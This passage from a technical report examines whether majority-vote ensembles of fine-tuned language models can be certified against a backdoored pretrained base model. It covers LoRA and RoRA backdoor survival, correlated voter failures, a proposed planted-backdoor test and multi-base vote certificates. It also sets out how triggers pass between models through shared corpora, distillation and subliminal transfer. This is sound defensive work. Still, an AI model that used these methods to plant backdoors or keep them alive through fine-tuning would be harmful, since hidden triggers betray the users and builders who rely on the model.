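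Short training could also matter, because the threshold falls as the update grows. LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so $\sigma_{\Delta}$ starts at zero and the threshold starts at infinity. AdamW, the optimiser in the preference-training experiment, moves each trained number by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At OLMo's peak rate of 0.00001, a number in $B$ can move about 0.0025 in 250 steps and 0.05 in 5,000.

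Raising $\alpha$ isn't a simple fix, because the theorem is about scaling a finished update, and changing $\alpha$ before training also changes what the update learns. Luong and Chen scaled finished LoRA updates in a backdoored LLaMA. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum at small and moderate scales and then dropped sharply, which is consistent with the theorem, but scaling by 128 also reduced accuracy on clean reviews.

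A real language model has many layers and isn't linear, so a builder can't use $s^*$ to certify a voter. Calculating $s^*$ also requires knowing the trigger, since $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}$ and $\rho_{\mathrm{tr}}$ both depend on the trigger. Even in the linear case, passing the threshold guarantees that the right label beats the attacker's, but the backdoor may also fail below the threshold.

### A regularised version of LoRA

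Luong and Chen use the same analysis to design RoRA, which changes LoRA in three ways. During training, it randomly drops 10% of the base weights' contribution, so the update has to learn more of the task. It also penalises updates that act in the same directions as the base weights, where the backdoor might be. After training, it enlarges the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the base weights.

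The last step sets $s=\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}/\sigma_{\Delta}$, which exceeds the threshold only if $\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is greater than $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}$. In the example above, it would give $s=20$, which is enough. Against a backdoor of strength 0.5, $s=20$ would be too small, because the threshold would be 25.

The table shows attack success rates after clean fine-tuning on SST-2.

| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
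|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, "mn" | 78% | 100% | 7% |
| BERT, sentence | 68% | 100% | 10% |
| RoBERTa, "mn" | 14% | 100% | 6% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9% | 87% | 17% |
| LLaMA, "mn" | 34% | 100% | 2% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14% | 100% | 12% |

Luong and Chen copied the first two columns of results from Zhao and colleagues, so those columns don't independently confirm the 2024 finding. The RoRA figures are the best of several runs. A builder who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which run is best, and should expect somewhat worse results. Tuning settings are hard to choose for the same reason. With LLaMA, dropping 5% of the base weights' contribution instead of 10% left the attack success rate at 54%, and an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have shown that 10% was better. Planting a harmless test backdoor could help the builder choose between runs and settings.

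Results on other datasets were less consistent. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, even full fine-tuning left every backdoor working at least 98% of the time. RoRA cut the success rate of the "mn" attack to about 5% in BERT and RoBERTa, but the sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa.

One explanation Luong and Chen give for LoRA's weakness is that their poisoned models were often good at the task before clean fine-tuning. One version of BERT already classified 86% of a set of customer reviews correctly, so LoRA had little left to learn and made only small adjustments. Someone building an ensemble who picks a base model because it already does the job well is likely to get the same result.

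The vote certificate still holds with RoRA, provided the builder fixes the random seed for the dropped weights and doesn't choose the settings by looking at all the shards. But Luong and Chen tested single models on whole datasets. With a shard of 100 examples, a method that makes each voter rely less on the base model could well make the voters less accurate and more likely to disagree, which would reduce the radius.

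### Freezing the early layers

Ghitu and Wicker also tried training LoRA updates in only the last three of OLMo's sixteen layers, so that the ensemble could answer requests faster. Running all 500 fully adapted voters one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for the base model. Freezing the first thirteen layers made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster.

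Most of this speed-up probably comes from running the frozen layers once and sharing the result. This takes 1,513 layer runs instead of 8,000, with 13 for the frozen part and 1,500 for the 500 separate endings. But the median radius was smaller, and accuracy fell from 67% to 54%.

They didn't test the effect on a backdoor in the base model, but it probably helps the backdoor survive. Every voter keeps any part of the backdoor in the first thirteen layers exactly as it was in the downloaded file. The last three layers might learn to ignore the backdoor's signal, but training on clean data doesn't specifically encourage this. Attackers can also deliberately place a backdoor early in the model, for example in the trigger word's embedding.

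Embeddings are a weak point even when no layers are frozen. Zhao and colleagues note that fine-tuning may leave a rare trigger word's embedding unchanged because the word rarely appears in the training text. A smaller shard contains fewer distinct words, so it is even less likely to include the trigger.

### Comparing the choices

In the table, M marks a measured effect and I marks an inferred one. Most of the measurements come from single models or from voters with a clean base model.

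| Choice | Certified radius | Cost | Accuracy | Expected survival of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More, smaller shards | Ceiling rises by the formula; median can rise or fall (M) | More voters to run for every answer (M) | Falls, less so with shared features (M) | Higher (I) |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | Unknown | A complete copy of the model for every voter (I) | Within about 4 points of LoRA on three text datasets (M) | Lower on two of the three, barely changed on the third (M) |
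| RoRA instead of LoRA | Could fall when shards are small (I) | Up to 17% more time per training step (M) | At most about 2 points lower on SST-2 (M) | Much lower for most backdoors tested (M) |
| Training only the last three layers | Median fell from 249 to 163 (M) | Up to 5.9 times faster to run (M) | Fell from 67% to 54% (M) | Higher (I) |
| More steps per voter on the same shard | Unknown | Training time grows in proportion (I) | May suffer from overfitting to a small shard (I) | Slightly lower: 20% to 17% in one coding agent (M) |

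No published study appears to have varied the number of shards with a poisoned base model, so the table's most important entry, the effect of smaller shards on backdoor survival, is an inference. A researcher could test it without much difficulty by planting a known backdoor in a base model, dividing one clean dataset into 20, 100 and 500 shards, and measuring the attack success rate in the voters each time. Giving every voter the same number of passes over its shard would match normal practice. A second set of runs, with the same number of training steps for every voter, would separate the effect of short training from that of having few examples.

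Until somebody does this, a builder has reason to prefer the smallest number of voters that covers a realistic attack on the fine-tuning data. If the builder thinks an attacker could insert at most 20 examples, the certificate needs a radius of 20, which requires a gap of 41 votes. An ensemble of 60 voters can reach that gap even with some disagreement. Each voter would then train on about 830 of the 50,000 tool-calling examples instead of 100, and the ensemble would need about an eighth as many model runs per answer as one with 500 voters. Full fine-tuning is also more practical with 60 voters. A model with a billion parameters takes about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 60 full copies need 120 gigabytes, while 500 would need a terabyte.

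## Measuring how many voters fail together

The experiments on survival measured single models. For instance, Wen and colleagues' backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after clean fine-tuning, but a builder can't predict from that figure alone how an ensemble would vote.

Suppose a backdoor in the 60-voter film-review ensemble has an average survival rate of 40%, meaning that the average voter gives the attacker's answer to 40% of triggered reviews and the right answer to the rest. The attacker needs 31 votes to win. If the voters respond independently, about 24 of them give the attacker's answer to a typical triggered review, and the attacker wins on only 4% of triggered reviews. But if the same 40% of triggered reviews set off the backdoor in every voter, the attacker wins on all of those reviews, or 40% of the total.

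When the survival rate is above one half, independence helps the attacker. At 60% survival, the attacker wins on 93% of reviews if the voters respond independently and on 60% if they respond together. Zhao and colleagues measured survival rates of 87% to 100% for the "mn" and sentence triggers after LoRA. At those rates, the attacker wins nearly always if the voters respond independently and at least 87% of the time if they respond together. A builder therefore benefits most from independence when fine-tuning removes the backdoor from more than half of the voters.

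### A correlation between the two extremes

The voters' responses can be correlated even though they learn from separate shards. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider models that learn from independent samples of data. If one such model gets an input $x$ wrong with probability $q_x$, then $t$ of them all get it wrong with probability $q_x^t$. The same reasoning applies to voters for a fixed base model and triggered input, if the fine-tuning examples are independent draws.

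A backdoored base model raises $q_x$ for all the voters at once, but the increase may vary by input, bringing $q_x$ nearly to 1 for some and hardly changing it for others. The voters' responses are then correlated across inputs, because an input that sets off one voter probably has a high $q_x$ and will set off others too.

The beta-binomial distribution describes this with two parameters. For each triggered input, it draws $q$ from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters $a$ and $b$. Each of the $k$ voters then responds with probability $q$. The average survival rate $p$ and the correlation $\rho$ between any two voters are

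$$p=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{a+b+1},$$

and the probability that exactly $j$ voters respond is

$$P(N=j)=\binom{k}{j}\frac{B(a+j,\;b+k-j)}{B(a,b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed this distribution for several programs written to do the same job. The table applies it to 60 voters.

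| Correlation $\rho$ | Attacker's chance of a majority at 40% survival | At 60% survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 93% |
| 1/21 | 19% | 77% |
| 1/6 | 31% | 67% |
| 1/2 | 38% | 61% |
| 1 (fully shared) | 40% | 60% |

Even a small correlation can greatly increase the attacker's chance of success. At 40% survival, a correlation of 1/21 raises it from 4% to 19%. With 60 voters, the random differences between them largely cancel out, so the attacker's chance depends mostly on how often $q$ is above one half.

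The model leaves out a good deal. It treats the voters as interchangeable, although some shards may remove a backdoor better than others. It also assumes that $q$ follows one smooth curve. Here are three cases with the same average survival rate of 40% and the same correlation of 1/6:

- On half of the inputs each voter responds with probability 0.6, and on the other half with probability 0.2. The attacker gets a majority on 46% of inputs.
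- The probability follows the beta distribution, and the attacker gets a majority on 31%.
- One input in ten sets off all 60 voters. On the rest, each voter responds with probability one third. The attacker gets a majority on only 10%, but nearly all of those votes are unanimous and carry the maximum certified radius of 29. In the beta-binomial case, a unanimous vote for the attacker happens about once in 10,000 inputs.

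*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. Chen also tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model with a single correlation parameter, fitted to the pairwise data, predicted 2.1%. Because 17 is a small count, the size of the gap is uncertain. A builder who fits one correlation to an ensemble could also underestimate how often all its members fail together, although Chen's statistical model isn't the beta-binomial.

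### Redundant machines and redundant programs

Reliability engineers often use a cruder tool for shared causes, the beta-factor model, which has nothing to do with the beta distribution. It divides a component's failure probability $Q$ into two parts. A fraction $\beta$ comes from causes that disable all the redundant components together, and the rest from causes that affect one component alone. For two pumps,

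$$P(\text{both fail})\approx \beta Q+\big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2.$$

If each pump fails once in 100 starts and $\beta$ is 0.1, both fail about once in 930 starts, compared with once in 10,000 if they were independent. A third pump would hardly help, because the first term doesn't depend on the number of pumps. In the last of the three cases above, a quarter of all the voters' responses come from inputs that set off every voter, so $\beta$ is 0.25.

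Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared causes of failure by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. This approach, called N-version programming, runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently.

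Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

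Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of them, three on 343 and four on 242, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

Students at the two universities made some of the same mistakes, so a shared course doesn't explain the result. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, which would make $q_x$ vary between inputs. If two programs each fail independently on input $x$ with probability $q_x$, they fail together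 with probability $q_x^2$, and the average of $q_x^2$ is larger than the square of the average $q_x$ whenever $q_x$ varies. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* credits Eckhardt and Lee with a theoretical result of this kind in 1985.

Knight and Leveson said that their result held for one application and didn't make N-version programming useless. No more than eight programs ever failed together, so a vote among all 27 would have been right on all one million inputs.

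Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still helped, since the average program failed on 387 of the million inputs and the average group of three failed on 131.

These programmers and agents shared a specification, a short function for comparing numbers and perhaps some habits, but each wrote the rest of their program separately. Fine-tuned voters start as identical copies of one pretrained model, so assuming that they fail independently is even harder to justify.

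### Models with a common origin

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems built from one pretrained model fail the same people. They divided the observed rate at which all the systems failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio above 1 means the failures overlap more than they would by chance.

The text experiments used the language model RoBERTa, adapted to four classification tasks. Linear probing, which freezes the pretrained model and trains only a classifier on top, produced more uniform failures than fine-tuning all the weights. A third method, BitFit, froze 99.92% of the pretrained parameters, yet its failures were only about as uniform as those of full fine-tuning. The share of frozen weights is therefore a poor guide to how much the resulting models fail together. This is a reason not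 to assume that LoRA voters fail together just because they share nearly all their weights.

In the image experiment, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Surprisingly, the models trained from scratch failed more uniformly than those built on the pretrained model CLIP, whether by probing or fine-tuning. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch had all picked up quirks of the same small dataset, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others. So sharing a pretrained model doesn't always make failures more uniform. In both experiments, however, each model had a different task, whereas an ensemble's voters all have the same one.

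Studies of finished language models have found large correlations between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, those that shared an architecture or developer agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

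Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to judge from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. They also give the exact relationship between correlation and joint error. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, both are wrong with probability

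$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two voters each respond to 40% of triggered inputs, they would both respond to 16% of those inputs if they were independent, 20% if their responses had a correlation of 1/6, and 40% if they always responded together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses correlation as a loss of votes. With $k$ voters and an average correlation $\rho$, the effective number of independent votes is

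$$k_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

When nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, their average correlation was 0.39, which made them worth only 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, 60 voters with a correlation of 1/6 are worth about 5.5, and adding more voters at that correlation could never raise the total above 6. The formula is useful for rough estimates, but no summary of pairwise correlations can distinguish the three cases described earlier.

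Of these comparisons, the one in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is closest to the case of a shared base model. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among groups of five programs achieved 44% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. The figure fell below 30% when one model had written all five programs in a group. But those programs were repeated attempts by one unchanged model, not the output of copies fine-tuned on separate data.

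These studies provide only indirect evidence about backdoors. Models make ordinary errors together because some questions are hard or ambiguous, or because their training data contain the same mistakes. A backdoor responds to a trigger that an attacker chose, often on inputs that are otherwise easy. A robust trigger could make every voter fail on every input that contains it, which is far more uniform than the errors in these studies. A fragile trigger might survive in some voters and not others, depending on small differences between shards. An error correlation of 0.36 between two related models is therefore not an estimate of $\rho$ for a backdoor.

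There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the voters of a partition ensemble from a deliberately backdoored base model and counted how many responded to the trigger. One may exist, since papers on backdoors and papers on certificates often use different terms. The gap is understandable because majority-vote defences assume that the attacker injects few samples compared with the size of the training set, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning (2020)*, a survey of poisoning attacks and defences. Ghitu and Wicker, and Gupta and Krishna, all attacked through the fine-tuning data, which fits that assumption.

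### Testing an ensemble with planted backdoors

A builder can run the missing experiment on their own ensemble. Planting a test backdoor and fine-tuning a single copy of the model, as described earlier, shows whether the backdoor survives, but measuring its effect on the vote requires training all the voters. The following protocol, based on the studies above, is a proposal that nobody has validated.

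1. Choose several harmless test backdoors with different kinds of trigger, such as a rare token, an ordinary sentence and a type of sentence structure. For a review classifier, the planted answer can be one of the usual labels. For a tool-calling ensemble, it can be a dummy tool that does nothing.
2. Plant each backdoor in a separate copy of the base model, and confirm that it works there before any fine-tuning.
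3. Build a complete ensemble from each copy, using the same shards, random seeds and training settings as the real one. Build one more from the base model without a planted backdoor.
4. Collect a few hundred inputs that none of the models has trained on and for which the planted answer is wrong. Run every input through every ensemble, both with and without the trigger.
5. Record each voter's answer to each input. For each backdoor, report how many inputs drew the planted answer from no voters, from one voter, from two, and so on up to all 60.

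The ensemble without a planted backdoor serves as the control. Some voters will give the planted answer by mistake, and a strange token or sentence may confuse even a clean model. If 12 voters call a triggered review negative in the test ensemble and 10 do so in the control, the backdoor accounts for very little. (The control can't show whether the base model already had a backdoor of its own, since nobody knows that trigger.)

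The full distribution matters because independent and shared failures can produce the same average. Suppose an average of 24 out of 60 voters fail. If between 15 and 33 fail on nearly every input, the voters are behaving almost independently and the attacker rarely wins. If the counts cluster near 0 and 60, a shared cause is deciding most of the votes. Kohli reports the distribution of errors for nine judges on 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51, while independent errors would have made all nine wrong on less than one item.

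Keeping the individual answers also lets the builder check whether the same voters respond every time. If 20 particular voters respond to every triggered input and the other 40 never do, the count is always 20 and the attacker never wins. The builder could then compare the shards of the two groups to see what removed the backdoor. Ron and colleagues similarly recorded whether each program passed or failed on each of the same million inputs, and used this to work out the result for all 17,296 possible groups of three.

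At the speed Ghitu and Wicker report for their 500 LoRA voters, five test ensembles and a control would take less than twelve hours, plus the time to plant the backdoors. Full fine-tuning would take much longer. The builder should label the planted copies clearly and delete them afterwards so that none ends up in the real system.

### How the test can mislead

Testing one backdoor on many inputs can create false confidence about other backdoors. If the attacker's answer wins on none of 300 reviews with the trigger "cf" in front, the Clopper-Pearson method (an exact binomial confidence limit, which Chen also uses) puts its true win rate below 1% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to similar reviews with the same planted backdoor.

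The sample of backdoors is much smaller, so it supports much weaker conclusions. If the builder plants ten and none wins the vote, the same method can only show that fewer than 26% of such backdoors would win. Even that figure assumes real backdoors are a random sample of the kind the builder plants, but an attacker picks the backdoor most likely to work and may have tested it against the same popular base model and fine-tuning method.

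A planted backdoor can also differ from a real one in ways that are hard to correct for. The builder will probably plant it with a short round of training just before the voters are fine-tuned. A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data has already been through the publisher's post-training, which may have weakened it, so the test could overstate the danger. The test would understate the danger if an attacker designed a far more effective backdoor than the builder's simple version, which they could do by making it survive fine-tuning or become active only because of it. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, as in the test on a single model.

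Similarly, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Ensemble builders have a further problem, because an attacker chooses the failure rather than leaving it to chance. The vote certificate avoids both problems for changes to the fine-tuning data, but no number of experiments with planted backdoors can extend it to the base model.

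## Using several pretrained models instead of one

A builder can extend the vote certificate to cover a poisoned pretrained model by fine-tuning the voters from several pretrained models instead of one. For example, the 60 film-review voters could start from five pretrained models, with 12 voters fine-tuned from each. An attacker who controls one of the five then controls at most 12 votes, and the proof can allow for those votes just as it allows for votes lost to poisoned fine-tuning examples.

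### Counting compromised bases

Suppose the voters form $m$ groups of $g$ voters each. Each group uses a different base model, and every voter still has its own shard. The attacker may replace up to $b$ base models with anything and may also make $r$ changes to the fine-tuning data. Let $a$ be the winning answer and $c$ a rival, and let $n_a^{(j)}$ and $n_c^{(j)}$ be their vote counts in group $j$.

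1. Group $j$ contributes $n_a^{(j)}-n_c^{(j)}$ votes to the lead of $a$ over $c$.
2. If the attacker compromises that group's base, the worst outcome is that all $g$ voters choose $c$, which makes the contribution $-g$. The lead therefore shrinks by at most $L_j(c)=g+n_a^{(j)}-n_c^{(j)}$.
3. The attacker does the most damage by choosing the $b$ groups with the largest losses. Call these losses $L_{(1)}(c),\dots,L_{(b)}(c)$.
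4. Each changed fine-tuning example still alters one shard and at most one vote, so it reduces the lead by at most two more.

The ensemble's answer is safe against $b$ compromised bases and $r$ changed examples together if, for every rival $c$,

$$n_a-n_c-\sum_{i=1}^{b}L_{(i)}(c)\;\ge\;2r+1.$$

The builder has to check every rival, because the overall runner-up isn't always the easiest one for an attacker to help.

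This directly extends the partition argument. Levine and Feizi proved the case $b=0$, and Finite Aggregation already counts the votes lost when one training example reaches several voters. The version for compromised pretrained models appears to be unpublished. In their paper on FCert, Wang and colleagues assume that a trusted party such as OpenAI, Meta or Google supplies the pretrained model, and leave the compromised case to future work.

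On the clean review, the 60 voters split 55 "positive" to 5 "mixed", a lead of 50. If each of five bases has 12 voters split 11 to 1, each bad base cuts the lead by $12+11-1=22$. One bad base leaves a lead of 28, enough for a radius of 13, and two leave 6, enough for a radius of 2. The table compares this with other ways of arranging the same 60 votes.

| Bases | Votes within each group | Radius with no bad base | One bad base | Two | Three |
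|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55–5 | 24 | Nothing | – | – |
| 3 | 18–2, 18–2, 19–1 | 24 | 5 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 | 11–1 in all five | 24 | 13 | 2 | Nothing |
| 5 | 12–0 in four, 7–5 in one | 24 | 12 | 0 | Nothing |
| 60 | One vote each | 24 | 23 | 22 | 21 |

A radius of 0 means that the bad bases alone cannot change the answer, but the proof does not allow any changed examples as well. The two rows with five bases have the same vote totals but different radii, so the builder has to record the votes by base.

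An ensemble needs at least $2b+1$ bases to tolerate $b$ bad ones, so it needs three to tolerate one and five to tolerate two. Even if the vote is unanimous, each bad base reduces the lead by $2g$, leaving $(m-2b)g$, which is positive only if $m$ is at least $2b+1$. A better proof couldn't lower this minimum, because with $2b$ bases or fewer, $b$ bad ones hold at least half of the votes and can always force at least a tie. A fourth base isn't enough to tolerate a second bad one, but it does let the ensemble tolerate more changed examples. With one bad base and 60 voters, the best possible radius is 9 with three bases and 14 with four.

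### What the certificate proves on a triggered input

Suppose one of the five bases has the "cf" backdoor, and the backdoor survives in all 12 of its voters. The other four groups each still vote 11 to 1 for "positive" over "mixed". On the triggered review the ensemble then casts 44 votes for "positive", 12 for "negative" and 4 for "mixed", so it gives the right answer. The certificate for one bad base still holds, with a radius of 4. (The lead over "negative" is 32, and losing one of the sound groups would cost 23 of it.)

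The builder can calculate from the current votes whether replacing any one base could change the answer, without knowing which base is bad or whether any is. If no single replacement can change the answer, then replacing a backdoored base with a sound one can't change it either. So as long as no more than one base is bad, the answer is the one that five sound bases would have given.

The voting pattern could also alert an operator, because all 12 voters from one base choose an answer that none of the other 48 gives. A harmless difference between pretrained models might produce the same pattern, but it is still worth investigating. An operator cannot make this comparison when every voter shares one base.

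The guarantee still holds only if at most $b$ bases are bad. If all five bases have the same backdoor, the vote is 60 to 0 for "negative", and the formula certifies that wrong answer against two bad bases and five changed examples.

A builder who is short of data could train every group on the same shards. Ghitu and Wicker made 20 voters from each of OLMo, Gemma and Qwen, using the same preference data. Pooling ensembles like these would give 60 voters from three bases, each trained on three times as much data as 60 separate shards would allow. But each example would help train three voters, one per base. For the three-base votes in the table, this would reduce the radius from 24 to 8 with no bad base, and from 5 to 2 with one bad base.

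### Shared web text

The certificate's guarantee depends on how many bases are bad, and one poisoning campaign may corrupt several. If it can corrupt two of the five, the relevant radius for the clean review is 2 instead of 13. If it can corrupt three, the certificate guarantees nothing.

Pretraining corpora overlap heavily, partly because developers build them from one another. *What's In My Big Data?*, a 2023 comparison of large text collections, found that half of the unique documents in RedPajama came from C4, an earlier filtered crawl of the web, and that half of the unique documents in OpenWebText were in The Pile, which uses OpenWebText as a source. But C4 documents made up only 0.04% of the English part of mC4, although both came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That figure may understate the overlap, because two developers can extract slightly different text from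 the same page.

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, searched for near-duplicates as well. More than 40% of the tokens in major Arabic web corpora were duplicated between sources, and about 1.3 billion tokens of Arabic text appeared in five corpora. Removing near-duplicates from combined corpora cut the Turkish collection by 45% and the Hindi one by about 41%. Alrashed and Orabona suggest keeping only documents that appear in at least two corpora, reasoning that separate teams found them worth keeping. Models trained on the resulting Arabic text did slightly better than models trained on the best single corpus. For an ensemble of several bases, however, this filter keeps the pages that could carry poison into more than one base.

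Some corpora overlap much less. *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, shares fewer than 2% of its pages with the thousand largest domains in FineWeb, a popular web corpus. But even a small overlap could be enough for an attack, since 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every model size that Souly and colleagues tested. The builder should therefore ask whether an attacker can get a few hundred documents into the shared part, however small that part is.

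### Common ancestors

Two models with different names may also descend from the same weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found extensive lines of descent. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models at least two rounds of adaptation away from the original account for 7% of downloads there. The documentation for these models may not name every ancestor.

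A builder with access to the weights can test whether two models have a common ancestor. The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that shuffling a network's hidden units, along with the weights that connect them, leaves its output unchanged. Two models that started from separate random weights would have their units in the same order only by chance, but a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units appear in the same order. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, it identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model that had trained on 750 billion further tokens.

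A publisher could defeat that test by shuffling the units before release. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which realigns the units first and also works when the architectures differ. It gives no exact error probability, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models in their experiments. They also used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were used to initialise Meta's smaller Llama 3.2-3B, so an ensemble built on those two models would not have two separate bases.

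Passing such a test rules out shared weights, but the same poisoned data may still have affected both models. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if their initial random weights were independent, even if both trained on the same corpus or one learned from the other's answers. The score in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) has the same limitation because it is designed to distinguish fine-tuned descendants from models that only imitate each other.

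### Models that learn from other models

Developers whose models a builder might combine commonly train on other models' outputs, a practice called distillation. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek trained models on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless but described distillation as common practice among developers worldwide, including American ones, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. An ensemble built on Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek could therefore combine three pretrained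 models that have unrelated weights but were trained partly on outputs from the same models.

Whether a shared teacher matters depends on what passes from teacher to student, and ordinary backdoors mostly don't pass. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models using a clean set of instructions. When the triggers were present, the teachers complied with between 10% and 93% of harmful requests, while the students complied with fewer than 6%. This is probably because the triggers were rare words that hardly ever appeared in the clean instructions, so the students rarely saw how the teachers responded to them.

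De Muri and colleagues then built a trigger from several common words that often occur separately in distillation data but seldom together. This backdoor reached success rates of about 60% in students, compared with a background rate of roughly 10% in students of a clean teacher. The attack worked through the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and a developer who copies only written answers from a commercial service may not have these. In the main experiment, the teacher was Llama 3.1-8B and the student was Llama 3.2-3B. Zhu and colleagues used their test to show that these two models are related, so the 60% figure is weak evidence about transfer between unrelated bases.

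A rare trigger passes from teacher to student much more easily if it also appears in the prompts the teacher answers. In Sumit, Rahman and colleagues' *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), 150 of 3,000 prompts ended in the string "tq", which made the teachers refuse. After distillation, students from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families refused 95% to 97% of such prompts. Llama and Gemma students learned almost as much from the 150 poisoned examples without any teacher. The small Qwen student refused only about 10% of the time without a teacher, but 62% when it trained on the teacher's written answers. So a poisoned set of prompts and answers can give several developers' models the same backdoor, even if those models have no teacher in common.

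Fine-tuning can pass general preferences from one model to another through text that never mentions them, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, a model instructed to love cats wrote lists of numbers, and another model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to favour cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile. It depended on the LoRA rank, disappeared under full fine-tuning, and usually faded when the system prompt changed after training. In one test, a Qwen model was trained under its default system prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. It then named the wolf in up to 50% of replies with that prompt and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Earlier work also found almost no transfer between different model families.

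A modified version of the attack does cross between model families. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 3 to favour a particular target while writing short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. After fine-tuning on the remaining answers, Llama 3.1-8B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 74% of tests and Qwen3-14B in 96%, compared with 0% after training on clean answers. Gemma 4, from the same family as the teacher, did so in only 6%. The attack worked even after another model had paraphrased every answer. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that hidden social bias also passed from one teacher to Llama, Mistral and OLMo models, even through programming examples.

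These datasets were entirely poisoned, and Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned answers mattered more than their number, so a developer who mixes a few model-written answers into a large corpus runs a smaller risk. But a developer who uses one model to write fine-tuning examples for all 60 voters recreates the problem that separate pretrained models were meant to solve, because that model influences every vote.

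A builder can handle all of these connections the same way, by listing the campaigns that seem possible and the bases each could reach. For each campaign, the builder subtracts the losses of all the groups it reaches from the lead. If two of the five bases share an ancestor and three share a corpus, the campaign through the corpus subtracts 66 votes from the clean review's lead of 50, so the answer has no certificate against that campaign. Replacing one of those three bases with a model from an unrelated corpus would restore a certificate, with a radius of 2.

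### Voting on generated text

Using several pretrained models works best when the voters choose from a fixed list, such as review labels or software tools. Ghitu and Wicker's voters generate longer replies by voting on one token at a time, which is simple because they share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers. One might treat "sanitize" as a single token and another might split it into "san" and "itize", so their votes for the same word would not match.

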